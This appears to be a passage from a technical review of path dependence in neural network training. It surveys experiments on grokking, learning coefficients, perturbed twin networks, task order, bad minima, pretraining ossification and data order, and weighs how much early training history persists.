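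Hebbar and Hubinger listed grokking as a reason to expect low path dependence, because it would wipe out the early circuits. Grokking did remove the memorised answers, but the Clock circuit that survived had also been forming since early in training. If a network's frequencies are settled that early, two runs could both grok and still keep different circuits for the rest of training.

The best evidence that training history doesn't matter comes from cases where a network goes back from a general rule to memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues in which memorising and generalising circuits compete, and weight decay favours the one that produces confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising requires larger weights as the training set grows, while a general rule requires about the same. Varma and colleagues therefore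 predicted that a network that had already grokked would return to memorising if trained further on few enough examples, and that a training set of intermediate size would lead to only partial generalisation. They then found both effects. On this account, the current training data and the weight decay determine which circuit the network keeps, at least when the choice is between memorising and a general rule.

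Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe the same replacement as a move towards simpler solutions, as measured by the local learning coefficient λ. They trained two-layer networks to add modulo 53, using 100 seeds. After the networks memorised the training questions, λ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on the held-out questions climbed. Training accuracy hardly changed.

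Their explanation comes from Bayesian statistics. Among solutions with about the same loss, those with a lower λ have more nearby parameter settings that also fit well, so they get more of the total probability. The advantage grows with the difference in λ and with the logarithm of the number of training examples.

Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but these don't establish that the general solution has the lower value. For 53 numbers and 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical general one, the reverse of the expected order. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first formula treats the first layer's weights as fixed. A trained network's λ can also be well below the second figure if the network has fewer distinct units than its width suggests. The measured fall in λ is therefore better evidence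 than the theory.

Cullen and colleagues also tracked the sum of the curvatures, which lets us check whether a drift towards flatter solutions could explain the change. The sum rose and fell along with λ until the networks had finished grokking. After that, λ continued to fall but the curvature rose again, so a drift towards flatter solutions can't have been the main cause of the change at that stage. They suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the networks while making the loss steeper in the directions that mattered.

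They acknowledge that the theory ranks solutions but doesn't describe how gradient descent moves between them. Gradient descent may not reach a solution with a low λ, even one that has most of the probability, if every path to it crosses regions as sharp as those Di Carlo and colleagues found between their classifiers.

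## Experiments that change a network's training history

If early training has no lasting effect, two networks with different histories should become alike after enough identical training. To test this, researchers give two copies of a network different histories, train both in the same way from then on, and look for remaining differences.

Whether training history matters depends on what the experiments compare. Two networks can have the same training loss but different accuracy on new examples. Even if their accuracy is the same, they may differ in their representations, which are the patterns of activity that stand for each input inside the network, or give different answers to inputs unlike the training data.

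### Splitting a run in two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers partway, copied each one, and finished training the two copies separately. The copies saw the training images in different random orders and with different random alterations. They then measured the error rate along the straight line between the finished copies' weights. If it rose by less than 2 percentage points, they called the network stable from the point where they copied it.

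| Network | Images | Share of training completed before the network was stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, copies split at the start of training ended up so far apart that the error between them rose to the level of random guessing. The ImageNet figures are for test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any split point Frankle and colleagues tried.

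Copies made later in training have less time to drift apart, and that alone might have made them look stable. To check, the researchers restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying and trained every pair for a full-length run. For both CIFAR-10 networks, the results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones.

These results count against the footnote's conclusion. If training drew every run towards the same solution, copies split at the start should have come back together, but they stayed apart. Copies split a fifth of the way through did not drift apart, which they should have done if training moved freely among dissimilar solutions. Each network seems to have settled in one region early and stayed there. Frankle and colleagues expected curved low-loss paths to join all the networks they trained, so the copies split at the start may have stayed apart even though a path between them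 existed.

Two copies trained with different data orders differ at every step, so this design can't show how small a difference is enough to separate them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) paused training, copied the network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same batches with the same random alterations to the batches. When they left the weights unchanged, the two copies stayed identical to the end of training, so any final difference came from the weight change.

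They compared the finished twins in four ways:

- the distance between their weights
- the loss barrier on the straight line between them
- the same barrier after reordering one twin's neurons to match the other's
- the difference between their representations, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA)

CKA compares which images in a fixed set two networks represent as similar. The researchers converted the CKA score to an angle, which is 0 degrees if the two patterns of similarity match and 90 degrees if they are unrelated.

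For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the starting weights by 0.01% of their overall size put a large barrier between the twins. So did changing a single weight by less than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces. Changes of the same size had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete (about 125 of 25,000 steps). Halfway through, only changes of about 10% still produced a barrier. Likewise, nudges in the group-intersection study had to come early in training to switch which group a network learned.

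Reordering the twins' neurons didn't lower the barriers at all, so the twins differed by more than neuron order. Kwok and colleagues allow that a better matching method might have lowered the barriers, but they think it unlikely, because the method they used does lower barriers between networks with different starting weights. The CKA angle also grew with the barrier. Test accuracy stayed between 88 and 90%, so a tiny early change altered how a network represented images with little effect on how well it classified them.

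The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where a small difference grows exponentially. Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially here, and the researchers don't know what causes the growth.

A longer warm-up (the early period when the learning rate rises from a low value) and a wider, shallower network each made training less sensitive. Even together, they didn't remove the sensitivity at the start of training. The effect of weight decay is unclear, because the main text lists it as increasing sensitivity and an appendix lists it as slightly reducing it. They also give conflicting descriptions of the effect of large batches.

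### Twins that start from a pretrained network

Pretrained networks are much less sensitive. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and found no measurable barrier between twin networks after changes of up to 1%. The twins' weights still ended about 39 units apart after a 0.001% change and about 40 units apart after a 1% change.

Hebbar and Hubinger had imagined that a network might return to the centre of its valley after a small nudge, while a large enough nudge would push it permanently over a ridge. The fine-tuned twins stayed in one connected region, which fits the idea of a valley. But they didn't return to a common centre, so the nudge still affected their weights.

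The results are less clear for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They suspect that very long pretraining makes a network brittle, but haven't tested this. Each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs.

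Pretraining doesn't always determine what fine-tuning will produce. Juneja and colleagues had already found that fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model can rely on different shortcuts. The perturbation experiments suggest that a longer shared training history may sometimes make such differences more likely.

### Learning two tasks in reverse order

A random nudge has no content, but a network's real history does. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, varied what networks learned first. Each pair of small image classifiers began with the same weights and trained in three phases:

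1. One network learned to recognise the digits 0 to 4 and the other the digits 5 to 9, for ten epochs.
2. They swapped tasks for another ten epochs.
3. Both trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

The swap requires a third phase because networks tend to forget an earlier task while learning the next one. Without this phase, the two networks would differ simply because they had last trained on different digits.

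Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate on test images and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 reached this standard within 10,000 steps of the third phase. To compare their representations, Mutlu used CKA at two of the later layers and defined a history score as

- 1 − (CKA at the first of these layers + CKA at the second)/2

A score of 0 means CKA finds no difference. The matched pairs scored 0.139 on average and gave different answers on about 3% of images.

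That 3% disagreement is close to the maximum possible, because two networks can disagree only on an image that at least one of them gets wrong. After 10,000 steps, the average error rates were 1.40% and 1.52%, so disagreement could not exceed 2.92%. The measured disagreement was 2.74%. If Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images, the two networks almost never made the same mistake.

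More training didn't make the networks in each pair more similar. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 after 50,000. The increase could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a decline. The effect also didn't depend on splitting the digits into two groups. When one task used upright digits and the other used the same digits rotated 90 degrees, all five pairs matched in accuracy and their scores averaged 0.162.

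Mutlu doesn't report these scores for a pair of networks that learned the tasks in the *same* order and differed only in some trivial way. Kwok and colleagues made twin networks diverge by changing one weight, so such a pair might well score about as high. The scores therefore show that the networks didn't become alike, but not that either one kept a trace of which task came first.

A further test gives a little evidence of such a trace. Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 steps of the third phase and trained a new linear classifier, called a probe, on each network's representations. With 50 labelled examples of each digit, probes on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were about 0.6 percentage points more accurate on average. Ordinary differences between runs favour neither order on average, so a consistent advantage for one must come from the order itself, unless it is a fluke.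 The result held when Mutlu repeated the test with several random starts for the probes. With 500 examples of each digit, the gap shrank to 0.1 points, so both kinds of network contained nearly the same information about the digits.

The training settings also made the networks unlikely to converge. Mutlu used no weight decay, and 50,000 steps amount to 128 passes through an easy data set, so the networks were probably changing little by the end of training.

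One possible cause of the persistence is that relu units can get stuck. A unit that is off for every image gets no gradient, so it can't change. Leaky relu avoids this by letting a small signal through. After 50,000 steps, leaky relu networks had a lower average score than ordinary ones (0.115 against 0.155), and the leaky network scored lower in all five pairs. Five pairs are too few to be conclusive, and Mutlu calls the evidence directional. All the experiments used MNIST and one small architecture, so the results may not apply to large networks.

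### Starting from a bad solution

Unlike Mutlu's task orders, the training history in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) was meant to be harmful. The researchers made several copies of each training image, blanked out some of the pixels, and gave every copy a random label. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. Once it had done so, the researchers continued training it on the original images with the true labels.

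The table gives the final test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Augmentation means randomly cropping and flipping the training images. Every network in the table fitted the true training labels almost perfectly.

| Method of training on the true labels | From random weights | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
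| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

With plain stochastic gradient descent, the early training on random labels lowered accuracy by nearly 29 percentage points, and by 40 on CIFAR-100. When augmentation and weight decay were used together, the starting point had almost no effect on accuracy. Momentum alone achieved the same result, although people don't usually think of it as regularisation. The momentum Liu and colleagues used makes each step effectively about ten times as large, which also increases the noise.

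The distances fit this account. After the switch to true labels, plain stochastic gradient descent moved the weight vector by only about 20% of its final length, just far enough to fit the new labels. With augmentation, weight decay and momentum, the vector moved by about 12 times its final length. By the triangle inequality, it must have started at least about 11 times as long as it ended, so shrinkage accounted for much of the distance.

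This differs from the movement in Hebbar and Hubinger's footnote, because a network that has memorised random labels has a high loss on the true ones. The regularised networks may never have reached a bad solution to the real task. An experiment in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) comes closer. It started with a network that had memorised random labels and then fitted the true ones, with zero training loss but a test accuracy of only 48%. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent can't move from there, but with label noise the network reached a test accuracy within 1% of a normally trained network's. The theory of drift under label noise predicts this kind of move from a bad solution to a much better one.

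Pretraining is a more realistic kind of early history, and it can also do harm. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models on Python code, either from scratch or after pretraining on ordinary text. Pretraining helped a lot when there was little code to learn from. A pretrained model with 40 million parameters, trained on 300,000 characters of code, did as well as the same model would have done without pretraining on about a thousand times as much code.

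When trained on more than 100 million characters of code, the smallest models, with a million parameters, did worse if they had been pretrained on text. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pretrained weights seem to have hardened. Small pretrained models failed to catch up with models trained only on code, even with 10 or 100 times as much code as a model of that size needs to get close to its best loss.

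A commenter under Hebbar and Hubinger's post cited ossification as evidence that current networks are highly path dependent, but that goes further than the experiment supports. Hernandez and colleagues chose their training settings for models that start from scratch. They say that better settings might have fixed the problem and that large models might behave differently. The affected models were also trained on more than 100 characters of code per parameter. The argument about high dimensions relies on spare parameters, so it gives little reason to expect that earlier training would stop mattering in models this small relative to their data.

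### Two routes to the same features

Grokking and steady learning are very different training histories, and researchers can switch between them by changing one setting. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) multiplied the starting weights by a constant while keeping the data, architecture and regularisation the same. Large starting weights led to grokking, and small ones led to steady learning.

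Their first task was to classify grids from the Ising model, a physics model in which each spin on a grid points up or down, as low-temperature or high-temperature. At low temperatures most neighbouring spins point the same way, and at high temperatures the spins are disordered. Two useful clues are the energy, which is lower when more neighbours point the same way, and the sum of all the spins. In both grokked and steadily trained networks, the neurons in the final layer followed the energy almost perfectly.

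The second task was addition modulo 113. Most neurons responded mainly to a single frequency after either route. Manning-Coe and colleagues measured this with a ratio that is 1 if all of a neuron's weight is on one wave, and 1/2 if it is split equally between the sine and cosine of one frequency. The ratio averaged 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones. *Same features, different encodings* reports that the two routes also led to the same features in a third task, recognising MNIST digits.

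The networks differed in how compactly they stored what they had learned. The researchers measured this by setting the smallest weights to zero and checking how much accuracy remained. On modular addition, networks trained steadily from small starting weights tolerated far more of this pruning than grokked ones did. In the most extreme case, removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%. The advantage disappeared with larger batches and never appeared in the Ising task.

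The measurements behind "same features" are too coarse to show that history doesn't matter. The ratio for modular addition measures whether a neuron has settled on one frequency, not which frequency, so two networks with no frequencies in common would count as having the same features. By the stricter standard that Chughtai and colleagues used on permutations, their features would be different. In the Ising task, the researchers included ordered grids that a network would misclassify if it relied on the total of the spins, so that the networks would learn the energy instead. That choice of data seems enough to explain why the two routes agree.

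The Ising networks also grokked differently from Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, where the Clock circuit formed long before test accuracy rose. While the Ising networks' test accuracy stayed flat, their weights shrank, but their representation of the energy didn't improve. So a new circuit doesn't always grow gradually alongside the old one.

### Natural variation and deliberate nudges

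In the comments under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, two commenters disagreed about what would count as evidence. One was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because repeated training runs give such similar results. The other took the opposite side of the bet and described an experiment with a toy classifier on a website, a ReLU network 500 neurons wide that learned to separate two groups of points.

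The experiment used an L1 regulariser, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so pushes many weights towards zero. Training with this penalty changed the shape of the boundary between the groups. When the commenter applied the penalty for about 100 steps and then removed it, the network was left with an unusual boundary that lasted at least 5,000 more steps.

The same commenter argued that replicability proves little. If all but one in 10^15 random starting points led to the same kind of network, repeated runs would look identical, but some simple change to training might still lead reliably to the rare alternative. Picking out a one-in-10^15 outcome takes only about 50 bits of information, and 100 steps with an unusual penalty can easily supply that much.

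The first commenter accepted that such a nudge would probably work but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference across the runs that normal training produces. So the two agreed about networks but disagreed about the term, which the first commenter used for natural variation between runs and the other used for sensitivity to deliberate changes. Hebbar and Hubinger's definition covers both.

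Natural variation matters to companies that follow the same training recipe. How a model responds to nudges matters more to a company that hopes to shape it with a small early intervention, or fears that someone else will.

The evidence for the first commenter's claim is weaker than it looked in 2022. Repeated runs do reach similar scores, but networks trained on brackets or grammar learned different rules depending on the seed. The toy classifier isn't strong evidence for the other side, either. The second commenter used exact gradients, which have no noise, and switched the regulariser off, so an early nudge should be expected to last. The commenter had thought that path independence, if it existed anywhere, would appear in a wide network with simple data and exact gradients.

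A recent claim about the order of training examples illustrates how far the two meanings could come apart. Order matters because each step changes the point at which the network computes its next gradient. Suppose a network takes a step of size η on batch A and then trains on batch B. To a first approximation, the gradient for B is

- ∇L_B − η H_B ∇L_A

where ∇L_A and ∇L_B are the gradients of the two batches before the first step, and H_B is the matrix of curvatures for batch B. The second term depends on which batch came first. With random shuffling, these terms point in varying directions and mostly cancel. A fixed order repeats them in every epoch, so they can add up.

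*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports a large effect of data order in networks trained on addition modulo 9,973, with about 0.3% of all possible questions as training data. Networks that saw the examples in one of two fixed orders reached 99.5% test accuracy within 700 epochs. When the same examples were reshuffled every epoch, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. Under a fixed order, networks from every seed also built their solution on the same basic frequency, which LeDoux traces to the structure of the order. If that is right, networks can reach consistent solutions across seeds and still be highly sensitive to data order, which most teams randomize.

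This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and others need to confirm such a large effect before anyone relies on it. LeDoux has published the code and estimates that the main result takes less than 36 hours to reproduce on one graphics processor. Even if others confirm the result, it doesn't test whether networks forget their early history, because the order continued throughout training.

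### Which differences last

Another commenter suggested that path dependence is low for loss but "moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours". The table sorts the findings the same way.

| What researchers compared | A difference lasted | Little or no difference lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Small models that read text before plentiful code (Hernandez and colleagues) | Twins with slightly different weights (Kwok and colleagues) |
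| Accuracy | Random labels first, then plain gradient descent (Liu and colleagues) | Random labels first, then augmentation and weight decay (Liu and colleagues); reversed tasks in 16 of 20 pairs (Mutlu) |
| Representations | Early perturbations (Kwok and colleagues); reversed tasks (Mutlu); compactness in modular addition (Manning-Coe and colleagues) | Energy feature in the Ising task (Manning-Coe and colleagues) |
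| Answers to individual new inputs | Reversed tasks, on about 3% of images (Mutlu); 100 steps of L1 regularisation, in one toy classifier | None of these experiments |

The findings broadly fit the commenter's suggestion, but part of the pattern comes from the measurements. Training pushes every network towards a low loss, so two networks will usually have similar losses whether or not their earlier training still affects them. By contrast, Kwok and colleagues found that even twins with no barrier between them had slightly different representations, so a difference in CKA doesn't necessarily mean that two networks use different circuits.

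Accuracy is more informative because the damage from random labels could have either lasted or faded, and the outcome depended on how the network trained afterwards. This supports another comment under the post, that path dependence is a property of each training process and that developers could choose to have more or less of it.

The last row is closest to Hebbar and Hubinger's concern, but it has the least evidence. MNIST test images closely resemble the training images, and the toy classifier is a single demonstration. The group-intersection study provides stronger evidence. Most networks that had first learned all of S5 retained it when they trained on only the shared questions, while few networks that started from random weights learned S5. Both kinds of network answered the shared questions correctly, but their training history largely determined how they answered the other questions.

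Regularisation might erase this kind of difference as well, as weight decay seemed to do with the first-bracket shortcut in Li and colleagues' networks.
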